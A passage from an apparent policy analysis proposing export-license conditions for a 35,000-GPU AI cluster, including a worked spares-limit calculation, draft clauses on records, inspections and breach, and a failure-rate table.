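None of this is available for the chips that G42 and Humain are buying now. Even if Nvidia wrote the firmware, an owner could refuse to install it on GPUs it already had. BIS could instead offer easier approval for a future generation of chips with the feature built in.

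### A worked condition for 35,000 GPUs

To set the spares limit, multiply the number of GPUs (N₀) by the assumed annual failure rate (λ) and the time the spares should last (T, in years). A 4% failure rate is a cautious guess for a new GB300 site. Ninety days leaves time to return failed units and receive replacements, with some room for disrupted shipping:

S = λ × N₀ × T = 0.04 × 35,000 × 90 ÷ 365 ≈ 345

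Rounding up gives 350 spares, or 1% of the cluster. A condition for the site could then read:

1. **Quantity.** The recipient may keep at most 35,350 GPUs at the site, including spares and failed units.
2. **Replacements.** The supplier ships a replacement only after it has received the failed GPU and checked its serial number. The export license covers 1,400 replacements a year, and BIS must approve any more.
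3. **Records.** The recipient runs Fleet Intelligence, or an equivalent that BIS accepts, on every server and gives BIS access to the data. Each month it also reports all serial numbers, its customers, their ultimate owners and the GPU-hours each one used.
4. **Inspections.** Inspectors may enter on 24 hours' notice and open any rack.
5. **Support.** Support contracts and vGPU license files last no more than one year. Suppliers may suspend work without liability when BIS tells them in writing to do so.
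6. **Breach.** A late report, an unexplained missing GPU, a refused inspection or service to a forbidden customer triggers the matching step in the table above. Steps 2 and 3 start automatically unless BIS waives them in writing.
7. **Security fixes.** The recipient keeps receiving fixes for the driver and firmware branches it already uses while it complies with clause 3.
8. **Restoration.** BIS decides within 14 days whether the recipient has remedied a breach. If it misses that deadline, parts and support resume.

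This table compares the limit with an ordinary 5% stock, assuming that nobody repairs the failed GPUs after a cut-off.

| Failures per year | 350 spares last | 1,750 spares last | Capacity after 3 years, 350 spares | Capacity after 3 years, 1,750 spares |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.8% | 15 months | 6 years | 99% | 100% |
| 4% | 3 months | 15 months | 90% | 93% |
| 9% | 6 weeks | 7 months | 77% | 80% |

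At a 4% failure rate, the tighter limit makes the cluster start shrinking a year earlier, but reduces the recipient's capacity after three years by less than four percentage points. BIS therefore shouldn't give up much in negotiations to get it. Clauses 3 and 4 matter more, because every other penalty depends on finding the breach.

BIS should also ask the server maker what it replaces when a GPU fails. Each tray in a GB300 rack holds four GPUs, so if technicians swap the whole tray, 350 spare GPUs would fill only 87 trays and cover about three weeks of failures. The limit would then have to be higher, or the recipient would need permission to reuse the three working GPUs in each tray.

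The 4% is a guess, but after a year BIS will be able to calculate the actual rate from the returned units. If the recipient sent back 700 failed GPUs, the rate would be 2% and the limit would fall to about 175. A recipient that exaggerated its failures to keep a larger stock would have to send back working GPUs.
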